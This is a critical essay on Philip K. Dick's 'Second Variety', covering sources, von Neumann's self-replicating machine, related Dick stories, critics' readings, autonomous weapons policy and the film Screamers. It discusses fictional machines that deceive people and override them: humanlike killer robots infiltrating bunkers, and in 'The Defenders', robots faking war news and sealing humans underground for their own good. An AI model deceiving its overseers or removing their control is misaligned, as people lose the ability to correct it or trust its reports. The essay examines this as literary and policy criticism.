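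Campbell's machines improve their own design, whereas Dick's factories seem to improve only the claws. Taylor and Dorin group Dick with Wright and Campbell as writers who present self-design as a way for machine evolution to speed itself up, and see their stories as forerunners of current ideas about superintelligence. Their description seems to me to fit Campbell better than Dick.

A made-up example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a machine's quality starts at 100. In one case, a factory whose skill never changes adds 10 points with each new model. In the other, each machine designs a successor 10% better than itself.

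| New models | Factory with fixed skill | Machines that design their successors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 140 | 146 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 |
| 50 | 600 | about 11,700 |

Factories that get better at designing would improve their machines faster and faster, unlike factories whose design skill stays the same. But the two are hard to tell apart after only four varieties, the most that anyone in the story counts. So even if Dick imagined factories that were getting better at designing, the characters would have had almost no chance to notice.

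### What does "Second Variety" add?

Earlier stories also had machines built to kill. Campbell's last machines are weapons of a sort, and in A. E. van Vogt's "M 33 in Andromeda" (1943), human explorers defeat an intelligence the size of a galaxy with a self-reproducing machine that makes torpedoes. In both stories the target is alien. Dick's claws are also first built to kill an enemy, but by the time the new varieties appear, the machines are designed to kill people on either side.

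Artificial people were not new either. The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" into English, resemble human beings because they replace human workers, and they don't need to be mistaken for people. The machines in "Second Variety" use their human appearance as a weapon. In the earlier stories of self-designing machines, at least as Taylor and Dorin describe them, no machine designs an imitation human so that people will let it in.

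Dick seems to have cared more about machines passing as human than about how the factories work. In a note on the story, he wrote that his "grand theme" emerges most fully in it, and he defined that theme as "who is human and who only appears (masquerading) as human". He doesn't mention self-design or evolution there.

A third difference is the possible rivalry between factories. In Henry Hasse's "He Who Shrank" (1936), as in "The Metal Giants", one intelligent machine designs and controls the others. Campbell's machines form a single line in which each generation replaces the one before. In "Second Variety", Tasso describes several factories that barely communicate, and nobody is in charge of them all.

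A closer parallel came later, in Anatoly Dneprov's Russian story "Crabs on the Island" (1958). An inventor releases small self-replicating robots on a desert island so that they will compete and evolve into better weapons, and one of them eventually kills him. Taylor and Dorin find echoes of "Second Variety" in it, though they don't claim that Dneprov had read Dick. An important difference is that Dneprov's inventor wants the machines to fight each other, which the UN in Dick's story never planned for.

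In "The Mechanical Mice" (1941), credited to Hugi, a "Robot Mother" sends out small machines to fetch the raw materials it needs to reproduce itself. Dick leaves this out. His claws carry off dead soldiers, but no one sees them use the bodies to build another factory.

Dick also leaves out any struggle over control of production. The robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* do most of the work in the factory that makes them, but they can't make the key living material without a secret formula. When they rebel, the surviving people hope to bargain with the formula, then find that someone has already destroyed it. According to Taylor and Dorin, Čapek is the only early writer in their survey who deals at any length with whether people might control how robots reproduce. The UN in "Second Variety" has no such formula to bargain with, because it apparently gave the plants everything they needed.

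### Can a machine build something more complex than itself?

In 1891 the American author Wilford Hall seems to have accepted that a machine might reproduce, but he argued that no inventor expects a machine to produce inventions more complex than itself. The idea is appealing because a factory has to hold the plan of whatever it makes, plus all the equipment for carrying out the plan, so it should always be more complicated than its product. If that were right, machines that make machines would have to get simpler with each generation.

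The mathematician John von Neumann had found a way around this by 1948. Taylor and Dorin describe his machine as having these parts:

- A building unit reads a description of a machine from a tape and builds that machine.
- A copying unit makes a second copy of any tape, without interpreting what is on it.
- A control unit coordinates the other two.

The three units together form a machine, *D*, which is given a tape that describes *D*. The building unit follows the description and produces a new *D*. The copying unit then duplicates the tape, and the new machine gets the duplicate. Each machine now has a tape and can repeat the process as long as it has parts.

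The tape only has to describe the three units, even though the new machine needs a tape too. If the tape also had to describe itself, it would have to contain a description of that description, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this regress by having the machine use the tape in two ways. It follows the tape once as a set of instructions, and copies it once as a string of symbols, without interpreting them.

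If the machine's tape describes *D* plus an extra device *F* that does other work, the offspring will have *F*, and so will its own offspring. If an error then changes the description of *F*, the copying unit will copy the error too, and the offspring's descendants will inherit the altered device. Most errors would presumably do harm, and one in the description of the building unit might stop the machine from reproducing at all. But some changes could make *F* more capable.

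This answers Hall, because the complexity of the product depends on the tape and not on the machine that reads it. If *D* has 1,000 parts, it can still follow a tape that describes a machine with 5,000. Hall could object that the tape itself holds all that information, so *D* and its tape together are no simpler than what they build. That is true of any one act of building, but the tape can grow from one generation to the next without any change to the building unit. Von Neumann showed that complexity can increase in this way, but not that it must or how long it would take.

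The argument was also far from a working factory. Von Neumann finished a detailed design only for an imaginary world made of a grid of squares, in which one machine with its tape would take up about 200,000 squares. He had put off the problem of fuel, and his design gave the machine no way to repair itself. The first computer implementation, with some simplifications, came about forty years later.

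Von Neumann's argument implies that even an old munitions plant could make something as intricate as David in "Second Variety", if it had sufficiently general tools and the right description. It is harder to explain who wrote that description. In von Neumann's scheme, new descriptions can arise from accidental changes that offspring inherit, but David appears too suddenly and too complete to have arisen that way. The claws are also almost the reverse of von Neumann's machine, since they can repair themselves but don't reproduce.

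### Did Dick know about von Neumann?

Taylor and Dorin's history contains no evidence that he did. They discuss both men at some length but report no connection between them.

The dates don't show whether von Neumann's ideas influenced Dick. Dick's agency had the manuscript of "Second Variety" in October 1952, and von Neumann lectured on his machine at Princeton in 1953. John Kemeny's article based partly on those lectures appeared in *Scientific American* in 1955, the year Dick published "Autofac", his story about factories that reproduce. There is no proof in this sequence that Dick saw the article. He could have heard of von Neumann's ideas earlier from another source, or never heard of them.

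Fred Stahl, an American student, programmed a world of self-copying programs in 1960. Taylor reports that Stahl recalled reading Kemeny's article at sixteen and later setting out to simulate an extended version of von Neumann's machine. A similar statement from Dick, in a letter or an interview, would be far better evidence than any comparison of dates.

The same caution applies to Wright and Campbell. Dick could easily have come across their stories, but the resemblance to "Second Variety" may have other causes. The novelist Samuel Butler suspected George Eliot of taking her 1879 chapter on self-reproducing machines from his *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin think she might have been alluding to Butler, but also that she knew enough of the science of her day to have had the idea independently. Eliot's narrator, asked where such ideas come from, says they seem to be "flying around in the air with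 other germs". By 1952, such ideas had been appearing in American magazines for a generation.

### Robots that stop the war

Dick's *The Defenders*, published four months before "Second Variety", also leaves a war between Americans and Russians to robots, but with nearly opposite results. Both populations have spent eight years underground making weapons, while robots called leadys do the fighting on a surface supposedly too radioactive for any living thing. People built the leadys in a hurry just before the war, and nobody in the story mentions one that designs or builds another.

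An American security officer named Franks notices that a leady that has just come from the surface isn't radioactive. He takes a small party up to look, against the robots' urgent advice, and insists on waiting for sunrise. A rooster crows, and then the light reaches a valley full of trees and farmhouses.

The leadys explain that they stopped the war as soon as the people had gone underground. They say they had to work out the war's purpose before they could continue it, and they could find none except perhaps a human need to direct hatred outward. They decided to let the hatred wear itself out. Since then they have destroyed the weapons people send up, maintained the cities, and faked news of a war. The visitors watch two leadys photographing a model of San Francisco in ruins, although the real city is intact.

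Both stories depend on machines that deceive people. A David lies in person to get into a bunker, whereas the leadys lie from a distance to keep people inside theirs. In both, people have handed the surface over to machines and must trust what they see through a view sight or on a screen. Franks finds a way to check one small part of the leadys' story, the radioactivity, for himself, which is more than most of Hendricks's side manages.

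The leadys also operate under restrictions about human life, which work much better than the tab. When frightened soldiers open fire, the leadys lose most of their ruling council without killing anyone. But people still lose control, because the restrictions don't stop the leadys from lying to them or blocking their way. When Franks tries to go back down, he finds that the leadys have fused the tunnel shut with heat bombs. The Russians had broken through several months earlier, and the leadys had sealed them out in the same way.

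Dick makes it easy to side with the leadys. Franks's first idea on discovering the hoax is to use it to win the war, so they have good reason to stop him. By the last scene the stranded Americans and Russians are on their way to share a village. But the leadys decided for everyone what people would suffer for this peace, and nobody could have overruled them if they had been wrong about history. Millions of people have worked for eight years on weapons that the robots scrapped on arrival. Before the trip, one traveler's wife compares life in the shelters to "dying slowly down here, like vermin in the ground", and at the end he leaves her there without knowing when he will see her again.

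The two stories also differ in how machines treat their orders. Rudi insists that the claws are machines with a job, and what the varieties do in front of Hendricks mostly supports this. The leadys had a job too, but they examined it and decided that it was pointless. Dick doesn't explain what in their construction made them act differently. The leadys also cooperate perfectly even though opposing armies built them, while the claws, which all come from one side, may be arming against each other.

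### Going back for the inventor's papers

"Jon's World" (1954) is set some years after "Second Variety", when the claws are gone and people are trying to rebuild a ruined Earth. Tasso therefore did not wipe out the human race after she reached the moon.

Caleb Ryan, one of the survivors, travels back in time with a companion named Kastner to get the papers of Schonerman, who invented the artificial brain that made the claws possible. The war has destroyed this knowledge, and the survivors need it to rebuild. They are not trying to prevent the claws from being made.

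They get the papers, but their interference with Schonerman's work erases the brain from history, so nobody ever builds it into a weapon. The two men return to a green and peaceful Earth where the claws have never existed, and Ryan recognises the world that his son Jon had seen in visions.

This sequel is the only one of Dick's three other stories in which people get rid of the machines completely, and they do it by accident. The soldiers in "Second Variety" keep making the excuse that the Russians would have invented the claws if their own side hadn't. If that were true, losing one man's research should only have delayed the claws or left the Soviet side to build them first, but in the sequel nobody else invents them. This suggests that Dick didn't regard the claws as inevitable, though the evidence is thin, because he may have just wanted a happy ending, and a time-travel story needs a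 single event to change.

### Factories that won't stop

"Autofac" appeared in *Galaxy Science Fiction* in November 1955. In the story, people set up a network of protected automatic factories during a world war to work out what the survivors needed, make it and deliver it. Five years later, the war is over, but people can no longer give the network instructions. The factories keep making and delivering goods, and they will eventually use up the Earth's resources.

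The people in one settlement try to get the network's attention. They smash a delivery, but the truck radios the factory and unloads an identical replacement. Next they pretend to be disgusted with the milk and receive a checklist for complaints. None of the listed faults will do, so they write in a blank space that the product is "thoroughly pizzled", a meaningless phrase. The factory responds by sending a roughly human-shaped machine to collect information. It can talk, but it can't handle concepts well enough for anyone to persuade it to shut the network down.

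Like David, the visitor in "Autofac" is a talking machine in human form that a factory sends to people's doors, but it comes to find out what is wrong with the milk and doesn't pretend to be anyone. The factories in "Autofac" aren't hostile to people, but they are dangerous because they keep doing something useful without limit.

The settlers then make neighbouring factories compete for scarce materials to set them against each other, and the factories go to war. Hendricks hopes for something similar at the end of "Second Variety", but in "Autofac" Dick shows the outcome, and the war doesn't help the settlers much. When the men later search a ruined factory for machinery they can use, they find a hidden level still sending out metal seeds, each of which can build a miniature factory. The claws are different machines, though, so we can't infer from this story what would have happened to them.

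The seeds in "Autofac" let a factory make more factories, which doesn't happen in "Second Variety", so "self-replicating" is the right word here. Taylor and Dorin say that self-repair, self-reproduction and evolution were central to several of Dick's later works, and they single out "Autofac" for its closing vision of the seeds travelling into space. They group it with Robert Moore Williams's 1938 story "Robots Return" as a case in which machines travel to other worlds in place of people. The comparison is apt, though Williams's robots, unlike Dick's seeds, originally set out with humans aboard.

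### The stories side by side

| Story | Who designs the machines? | What do they aim at? | Do they reproduce? | How do people lose control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Automata" (1929) | People at first, then the machines | No single stated goal | Yes | The machines stop needing people to service them |
| "The Last Evolution" (1932) | The machines, in successive rounds | Defeating invaders | Yes | The invasion wipes people out |
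| "The Machine" (1935) | People at first, then the machine | Improving itself, then caring for people | It makes better versions of itself | People become dependent on it |
| "The Defenders" (1953) | People | War at first, then peace | No sign of it | They rely on the robots' reports, and the robots seal the tunnels |
| "Second Variety" (1953) | Technicians at first, then the factories | Killing people | Factories make claws, but no factory is seen to copy itself | They leave the factories unattended |
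| "Jon's World" (1954) | The claws, according to Ryan | Killing people | Factories make claws, as before | The army puts Schonerman's brain into weapons |
| "Autofac" (1955) | People design the network; a factory makes the seeds | Producing and delivering goods | Yes, by means of the seeds | The war cuts the factories off from human instructions |

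## How have critics read the story?

The earliest interpretation of "Second Variety" in print is its 1953 magazine blurb. According to the blurb, as reproduced in Margins' *Second Variety and Other Stories*, once the claws began to imitate their creators, "it was time for the human race to make peace". On this view, the machines are a common enemy that gives both armies a reason to stop fighting. The opening supports this reading, since the Soviet command asks for a meeting and the UN sends an officer, Hendricks, the same day. But when he arrives, the people who wanted to talk to him are dead.

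Later critics have written a great deal about Dick, and at least one scholarly journal stopped considering essays on him for a while, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Dick, Philip K*. Little of this criticism covers "Second Variety", and even that long entry discusses the story only as the source of a film. Critics who mention it tend to give it a sentence or a few paragraphs before turning to the novels. Most of them treat it as a warning about weapons, a product of the Cold War, or an early exploration of who is human.

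### A warning about weapons

Barlow (1991) discusses the story for several paragraphs in *Victimized Victimizers*, an essay mainly about two of Dick's 1960s novels. He argues that the machines' actions "are man's responsibility" because people made the claws to become more efficient as they learned how to kill, and gave them a purpose too narrow to let them stop once the war was won.

Barlow thinks the Americans' motive was reprisal, because there was hardly anything left to win. He contrasts them with the defeated Americans in Theodore Sturgeon's story "Thunder and Roses", who see that reprisal is useless. When Tasso wants to shoot Klaus for killing Rudi, Hendricks says "No more killing." The war planners never call for an end to the killing, and so they kill their enemies and themselves.

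The contrast between Hendricks and the planners is good, but reprisal explains only part of what the UN does. When the first claws appeared, the invaders had practically won, and the UN had a military reason to try anything that might stop them. Barlow himself calls the first claws an act of desperation. Reprisal fits the opening scene better, because the claws are winning by then and the men on watch let them cut a lone runner to pieces.

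Barlow's argument also rests partly on details that are not in the story. He writes that the weapons are programmed to be aware of failure and that they construct their own replacements, but nobody in the story mentions such a program. If there were one, the technicians would have built in the ability they later lost control of. Without it, they are to blame for making the claws and leaving the factories unattended, but we can't say they designed the claws to redesign themselves.

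He also ends his summary with several Tassos and several Klauses fighting each other and the other types. In the magazine text, no second Klaus appears and the machines in the last scene do not fight. This error matters less to his argument, which is about the people who made the claws, but it makes the ending look like proof of a war between the varieties, when Hendricks only infers one from a bomb.

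Barlow compares the claws with the robots in Dick's story "Nanny", which look after children. Their manufacturers secretly program them to fight each other, and each new model is stronger than the last, so parents have to keep buying replacements. The manufacturers do this deliberately, whereas the UN did not foresee the new claws. Barlow thinks this difference matters little, because Dick judges actions by their effects.

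That is hard to accept if responsibility means blame, but easier if it means having to answer for the damage. Most people would blame a company that deliberately builds a violent nursemaid more than an army that failed to foresee David. But someone who keeps a tiger may have to pay for what it does when it escapes, even if he locked it up carefully. The UN is in a worse position than the tiger's owner, because its soldiers already thought the factories too dangerous to approach.

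Barlow draws from these stories the more general principle that we should judge things by what they do, not by what we expect them to do. He has androids in mind, and the principle has some appeal as a rule for treating them fairly. But it would make it difficult to heed a warning about a weapon, because that means rejecting the weapon before it has done the harm.

The Vanderbilt exhibition page presents the story as a cautionary tale about autonomous drones, AI warfare and unchecked machine evolution, in which the machines "become self-governing and exceed their programmed limits". Barlow, by contrast, thinks the machines keep to their purpose too closely. The two readings call for different remedies. Making the claws obey more reliably would help if they have stopped obeying, but if they are obeying a bad order, it would only make them better at carrying it out.

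The best evidence for the curators is that the new varieties ignore the tabs. But the reviewer at SFF Remembrance supposes that the military couldn't program the claws to be loyal to one side, and compares them to rocket-propelled grenades. The claws always attacked any warm body, and the tabs only protected the people wearing them. A machine that gets past the tab is therefore still doing the claws' original work, which favours Barlow. However, nobody seems to have ordered the machines to design new ones, which favours the curators.

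In ZNetwork's *Killing Ourselves With Technology*, activist and writer Pete Dolack uses the story to argue against autonomous weapons. He is most interested in the soldiers' excuse that the other side would have invented the claws. He sees in it a general willingness to justify anything by what an enemy might do, and adds that "no culture has a monopoly on such thoughts." He calls the story a warning and says that nobody, including Dick, is a prophet.

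Dolack agrees with the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke that no technology is evil, only the uses people make of it. He also says that nobody could control autonomous weapons once someone unleashed them. These claims are compatible if the evil use is the decision to build and release the weapon, and if that decision is the last choice anyone has. Otherwise they seem to conflict, because good intentions would not help the owner of a weapon he couldn't control. The situation in "Second Variety" is close to this, since no character knows of a way to switch a factory off.

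More recently, *Avoiding the AI Apocalypse* (2026), a post on a philosophy blog, argues against building autonomous killbots. It groups the story with the *Terminator* films as a tale of machines that exterminate their makers, and notes that the claws come to kill soldiers who are technically on their own side. For the author, the most telling detail is Hendricks's last thought, that the claws are already making weapons to destroy each other.

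Sellers of reprints have adopted the same reading. The retailer Mighty Ape advertises an edition by calling the story one of the first to "warn against the rise of Weaponized AI", though advertising is weak evidence of how people read the story.

One objection to all these readings is that in "The Defenders", which Dick published the same year, robots take over a war and end it. So Dick can't have been warning against handing a war to machines in general. Barlow answers that these robots can judge what their actions will lead to, while the claws can only destroy. The warning would then be against machines that kill without that kind of judgement, a narrower claim that both stories support.

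Another objection is that a useful warning should identify something people could have done differently. The UN built the claws while it was losing to an enemy that had struck first, so a reader could reasonably conclude that they were the least bad option at the time. The best reply is that building the claws and leaving the factories to run unattended were separate decisions, and the UN had far less excuse for continuing to leave the factories alone once the claws were winning.

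### A Cold War story

The reviewer at SFF Remembrance calls "Second Variety" "a Cold War story from start to finish" and thinks knowing its historical context is part of the pleasure of reading it. The reviewer says it must have been easy to imagine the worst in the early 1950s, and that the story's constant uncertainty makes the claws more frightening than they would be by themselves. The reviewer also notes that the destruction goes on after the people stop fighting, as the machines continue humanity's "work".

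The critic Darko Suvin made a similar connection in one sentence of *Philip K. Dick's Opus* (1975). He lists the story with "Breakfast at Twilight" and "War Veteran" as examples of how Dick's early fiction deals with Cold War politics, "paranoiac militarism", mass hysteria organised by politicians, and the spread of government dictatorship. Cold War politics and militarism are obvious in "Second Variety", but the other two themes are hard to find. No politician appears, and the only government is a distant one on the moon, represented by a general on a screen. Suvin was describing a group of stories, so not every theme has to apply to each of them.

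In a footnote, one critic ranks Dick's stories clearly below the novels, which he says develop the same themes more fully. He also thinks the early novels go further politically because they show the ruling circles from inside as well as the ordinary people under them. "Second Variety" shows only the people at the bottom, who don't know what their rulers are thinking.

Some readers go further and see the two sides becoming alike. Their best evidence is Tasso's joke about the identical Davids, whom she calls "perfect socialism". At first the joke seems to be a Russian mocking her own government, or an American writer joking to his readers that citizens are interchangeable under communism.

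The joke changes when we remember that the Davids come from factories the American side set up to fight communists. The side that was supposed to be defending individual people has therefore mass-produced interchangeable citizens. The joke changes again at the end, when two Tassos walk over the ash, because the woman who made the joke is interchangeable too.

Other details also suggest that the two sides are alike. Both armies live underground and watch the surface from their bunkers. The claws never distinguish one uniform from the other, and by the second evening people have little reason to either. Rudi, the only real human Hendricks meets on the Soviet side, is a Polish conscript who talks to him as one tired soldier to another.

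The two sides do differ, though. The Soviet Union attacks first and destroys most of North America, and only the UN builds the claws. Critics who read the story as strictly even-handed would have to explain why Dick gives each side a different kind of guilt. They could answer that the sides don't need the same history to end up in the same condition. This seems right, but it weakens their reading, because two enemies that a third party is killing will usually end up in the same condition whatever they were like before.

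In a 2011 review for *Strange Horizons*, T. S. Miller says the story's "crawling paranoia" evokes John Carpenter's film *The Thing* (1982) and the John W. Campbell story it was based on, "Who Goes There?" He gives a more openly political reading of "The Hood Maker", another of Dick's early stories in the same volume. He calls it one of the most blatant satires on McCarthyism disguised as science fiction that he has come across, and takes its "loyalty probes" as a pun on the loyalty oaths of the time.

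Miller doesn't say that "Second Variety" is about McCarthyism, but the cellar scene offers some support for that reading. Klaus, who is himself the infiltrator, kills Rudi as a secret enemy on the evidence of a noise. If Dick had the anti-communist investigations in mind, he was at least as interested in false accusation as in hidden enemies.

Campbell's story is also a problem for the Cold War reading. It appeared in 1938, before the Cold War, and already has a small group of isolated men, any of whom may be a monster in disguise, so Dick didn't need McCarthyism to think of the situation. It may be more revealing that Dick's characters never find a test for the impostors, while Campbell's men win by discovering that a drop of the monster's blood tries to escape a hot wire.

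The machines don't fit the role of communist agents very well either, because the ones that take Hendricks's bunker come from his own side's factories. The Cold War reading is probably more convincing if it treats the story as being about the suspicion such a conflict produces, without matching each machine to a real enemy.

### Dick's "grand theme"

Dick wrote a note on "Second Variety" for *The Best of Philip K. Dick*, which Ballantine published in 1977, about 25 years after he wrote the story. He calls the question of who is human his "grand theme" and says it emerges most fully in this story. Unless we can answer it, he writes, "we cannot even be certain of our own selves", as Margins quotes him. He adds that no question is as important to him and that the answer comes very hard.

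The note's concern with telling people from impostors fits "Second Variety" exactly, but its concern with being certain of ourselves does not. Tasso tells Hendricks that Klaus suspects him of being the Second Variety, but Hendricks never wonders whether Klaus is right, and Dick gives the reader no reason to.

Dick's "Impostor", which came out a month later, does raise that doubt. The authorities arrest Spence Olham and tell him that he is an alien robot with a bomb inside. He believes he is human and tries to prove it. Then he finds the real Olham's body, begins to say that he must be the robot, and blows up. Barlow suggests that "Impostor" may be the earliest clear ancestor of Dick's later treatment of androids. "Impostor" covers more of Dick's note than "Second Variety" does, so Dick's claim that the theme emerges "most fully" in "Second Variety" is open to question. He may have meant only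 that the masquerade is more elaborate there, with four disguises and two machines in the same room.

In another note, on "Human Is", Dick defines being human by kindness. "It's how kind you are," he writes, and he calls that story his credo. His agency received the story on 2 February 1953, four months after "Second Variety". In his note on "Second Variety", he asks instead how we can recognise a human being.

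Tasso shows that defining what makes someone human is a very different problem from recognizing who is human. She drags Hendricks away from the Davids and makes him coffee. If he judged by kindness, she would look more human than the men who watched the runner die. Dick could save his definition by saying that she was never kind, because she only wanted to get to the moon. But Hendricks can't see her motives, and by the time he knows them she has the rocket. Kindness may be what makes people human, but it doesn't help a sentry much in identifying them, because the machines can imitate it.

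Barlow finds the same idea in the cellar scene. He says Dick defines human beings by their ability to care what happens to others, so Hendricks affirms his humanity when he stops Tasso from shooting Klaus. Barlow also sees that moment as the beginning of Hendricks's downfall. In Barlow's account, Hendricks later trusts Tasso because he thinks only a human being would have rescued him.

Hendricks was decent to spare Klaus, but it isn't clear that this decision ruins him. If he had let Tasso fire, he would have seen gears instead of blood, concluded that the Second Variety was dead, and trusted Tasso from that night on. By the time he gives her the map, she has already knocked him down, and he acts more from need than from trust.

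Dick's later speeches and essays are less useful for this story than for his novels, but one passage in "The Android and the Human" (1972) is somewhat relevant. As Barlow quotes it, Dick says that while our surroundings become more animate, people may be becoming inanimate, "directed by built-in tropisms, rather than leading". A tropism is an automatic movement in response to an outside stimulus, such as a plant's growth toward light.

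The claws automatically go toward warmth, and the soldiers behave in a similarly predictable way. A sentry who sees a child alone opens the lid, a response predictable enough for the factories to exploit when they build the next David. The men on watch also repeat the same excuse for the claws in nearly the same words. Barlow describes people like this with Patricia Warrick's phrase "metaphorical androids". Warrick had written about Dick's artificial beings in "The Labyrinthian Process of the Artificial", a 1979 article in *Extrapolation*.

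The comparison is unfair to the sentry. A plant doesn't hesitate, but Hendricks does when David asks to come along, and he has reasons both to agree and to refuse. Feeling nothing would not have made him more human. Dick also gave the speech twenty years after he wrote the story, so it shows where his thinking went later but can't show what he had in mind in 1952.

In his essay "Man, Android, and Machine", which Barlow quotes, Dick defines an android as "a thing somehow generated to deceive us in a cruel way". This definition fits Tasso better, although Dick wrote it later still. Barlow considers it inadequate for Dick's work as a whole, because in other stories androids have lives of their own and humans do plenty of the deceiving. In "Second Variety", however, machines tell every important lie.

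### Does the note replace the weapons reading?

Dick's emphatic comment deserves some weight, since he knew what had interested him. But he made it after writing several novels about androids, including *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), when he was looking back for the beginnings of a theme he now cared about more than any other. He could easily have overlooked the weapons, even though killing robots appear on the story's first page. His comment doesn't mention the weapons, but it doesn't deny that the story is about them.

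The story's disguises depend on its weapons more than the reverse. Without the disguises, it would still have the runner's death, the history of the war and the unattended factories, and it would still be about weapons out of control, though it would be less memorable. If David weren't a weapon, he would be a strange boy who doesn't eat, and nobody would need to know what he was before opening a door.

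However, the title, the cellar scenes and the betrayal at the rocket are all about who is human, and that question takes up most of the story. Dick is right in his note about where the suspense comes from. But that doesn't make the warning only background, because the characters would have nothing to fear without the machines it warns about.

Miller brings the two readings together in his discussion of the ending. He thinks the main twist is predictable for anyone who knows Dick or the science fiction of the period. But he finds a second twist in the final lines, which he calls a reflection on humanity and inhumanity "much grimmer and more substantial than a mere clever gimmick". He doesn't elaborate, but presumably he means that Dick uses the bomb in the last line to answer his question about who is human, by showing that the machines resemble people most closely when they start making weapons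 against their own kind.

### What editors did with it

"Second Variety" appeared in at least sixteen anthologies between 1954 and 2001. The early ones were mostly general selections of science fiction, but from 1984 many had a theme, and the themes show which part of the story the editors thought would attract readers.

| Year | Anthology | What the title promises |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | *Machines That Kill* | Lethal machines |
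| 1984 | *Robots, Androids, and Mechanical Oddities* | Artificial beings |
| 1991 | *Robot Warriors* | Robots at war |
| 1995 | *Horror Stories* | Fear |
| 1999 | *Future War* | War |
| 2001 | *The Best Military Science Fiction of the 20th Century* | War |

In 1984, Fred Saberhagen and Martin H. Greenberg included the story in a book about machines that kill, while Patricia Warrick included it in a collection of Dick's own fiction about artificial beings. The story could therefore be presented as being about weapons or about androids.

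War is the most common theme in the table, but an anthology's title is weak evidence of how its editors read the story. The title has to suit all the other stories in the book, and an editor may choose a story just because it is good. The choices also aren't independent. Greenberg co-edited at least five of the anthologies that include "Second Variety", so some of the apparent agreement reflects his taste.

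Its copyright status probably also helped the story circulate. The volunteers who prepared Project Gutenberg's 2010 edition found no evidence that anyone had renewed the American copyright on the magazine. Small publishers can therefore reprint the story freely and advertise it however they like, which may be one reason so much recent sales copy presents it as a prediction about AI.

Dick's own interpretation isn't always printed with the story. Miller reviewed an advance copy of a new collected edition, and the notes at the back omitted Dick's note on "Second Variety", which Miller thought was arguably the most important story in the book. The copy instead included a note on a story that the volume didn't contain.

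### How close are the claws to real weapons?

Much of what frightens the soldiers doesn't depend on intelligent machines. A land mine also kills whoever steps on it, without anyone deciding to kill that person. The small claws that bury themselves in the ash and wait are, in effect, mines that can chase people. Many countries agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines, largely because they kill soldiers and civilians alike and go on killing after a war ends. Both objections apply to the first claws, before any factory has designed anything.

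The tab also resembles the radio equipment that has identified military aircraft to their own side since the Second World War. If that equipment fails, a friendly aircraft can look like an enemy, just as a UN soldier who loses his tab becomes a target for the claws. The tab is better in one respect, because it disables the claw instead of relying on it to recognise a friend. But it protects only people who wear one, which would leave out civilians, prisoners, surrendering enemies and the runner who came with a message.

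Drones and the story's claws are harder to compare on distance from oversight. Dolack describes a drone operator who sits thousands of miles from the people he attacks. The UN's leaders on the moon are even farther away, but the drone operator still chooses a target, while nobody chooses for the claws. The Vanderbilt curators' phrase "autonomous drones" therefore suits the story only if it means drones that select their own targets.

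The story's main addition is a weapon system that designs its successors. Software can help engineers design a weapon, but the plot of "Second Variety" requires a factory to decide to make a new type, design it, find the materials and send it into battle without anyone noticing.

| Feature of the claws | Real counterpart | What the story adds |
|---|---|---|
| They kill without a human decision about each victim | Land mines | The claws move, hunt and attack in groups |
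| Tabs keep them away from friendly soldiers | Radio identification of aircraft | New types appear that the tabs don't stop |
| Their commanders are far away | Remotely operated drones | Nobody supervises the targets or the factories |
| The factories design new types | Software that helps human engineers | No human being orders, reviews or even knows about the design |

The last row affects what kind of rule would help. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, required designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also required senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before use. The requirement for human judgement would have ruled out the first claws. A review before use would have been the more relevant safeguard against the varieties, but officials can review a new weapon only if they know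 it exists, and Hendricks learns of the new types from enemy soldiers in a cellar.

People who cite the story in arguments about weapons tend to treat machines that kill whoever is in front of them and weapons that redesign themselves as a single danger. The first danger has real precedents, and the story presents it vividly. The story offers no such support for the second, because Dick never explains how the factories redesign the weapons. Readers can't judge from an invented war how likely either danger is, but the story can help them notice a combination they might have missed, such as a weapon that people inspect less as it becomes more dangerous, because inspecting it is too risky.

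Another worry is that robots with human faces distract people from ordinary machines that kill by mistake. The story opens with two soldiers letting a small metal sphere kill a man who is carrying a message, but readers who remember only the humanlike Tasso and David may conclude that autonomous weapons will be dangerous only once they can pass for human.

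## What did the film Screamers change?

*Screamers* follows the plot of "Second Variety" closely for most of its length. An officer sets out to discuss peace at an enemy outpost, a boy with a teddy bear joins him on the way, and the survivors he meets already know what the boy is. The biggest change comes at the end. In Dick's story, Tasso takes the only seat on the rocket, but in the film her counterpart dies defending the hero from another copy of herself.

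The Canadian director Christian Duguay shot the film in Quebec, partly in a quarry and partly in Montreal's Olympic Stadium. Peter Weller, the star of *RoboCop*, plays the officer, now named Hendricksson. The film cost $14 million. It premiered in Toronto in September 1995 and opened in the United States the following January. It earned about $5.7 million in the United States and Canada and about $7 million worldwide, half its budget.

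### Fourteen years from script to film

Dan O'Bannon, who wrote *Alien* (1979), finished adapting the story in 1981, though The Spokesman-Review's *If You Like Sci-Fi Action Thrillers, ‘Screamers’ Is For You* gives the date as 1980. He had also adapted the Dick story that became *Total Recall* (1990). By 1983 the effects designer Tom Naud held an option on the script, but he never made the film.

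Erickson (2019), in *Screamers*, reviews a Blu-ray edition that includes interviews with Duguay, the producer Tom Berry, the second screenwriter Miguel Tejada-Flores and the actress Jennifer Rubin. He reports that the project passed through a series of possible producers, amid bankruptcies and legal disputes. He repeatedly heard that it had to be "pried away from a bankrupt company."

Allegro Films of Montreal finally put the script into production without O'Bannon's knowledge, according to Inverse. In a 1996 interview with the magazine *Starlog*, O'Bannon said he found out after the film's release, when his agent called about his writing credit. Tejada-Flores had rewritten the script by then. O'Bannon said the new version kept much of his plot and many of his characters but changed much of the dialogue. The Bedlam Files, a small review site, says Duguay and Weller also did some of the rewriting.

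So many people were involved that it is hard to say who thought of most of the changes, but we know a little more about the ending. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Screamers*, the survivors in O'Bannon's version escape to a colony that is supposed to be free of the machines and find them already there. The filmmakers cut this back because of its cost. O'Bannon's ending sounds closer to Dick's, since in both the machines reach the one place where people expected to be safe.

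### A strike instead of a world war

The film takes place in 2078 on the mining planet Sirius 6B. Bitel (2020) summarises its opening history in *Discover the out-of-time futurism of this 90s Philip K Dick adaptation*. Twenty years earlier, a mining corporation, the New Economic Bloc (NEB), discovered a new energy source there. When the miners learned that extracting it released radiation, they formed the Alliance and stopped work. The strike became a war, and the NEB dropped nuclear weapons on the planet's civilians. Only the invention of the screamers saved the surviving miners.

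Like Dick's UN, the Alliance is therefore losing badly until it invents a new weapon. But its decision to build the screamers is easier to excuse, because its members are workers whose employer first poisoned and then bombed them. Both of Dick's armies belong to great powers.

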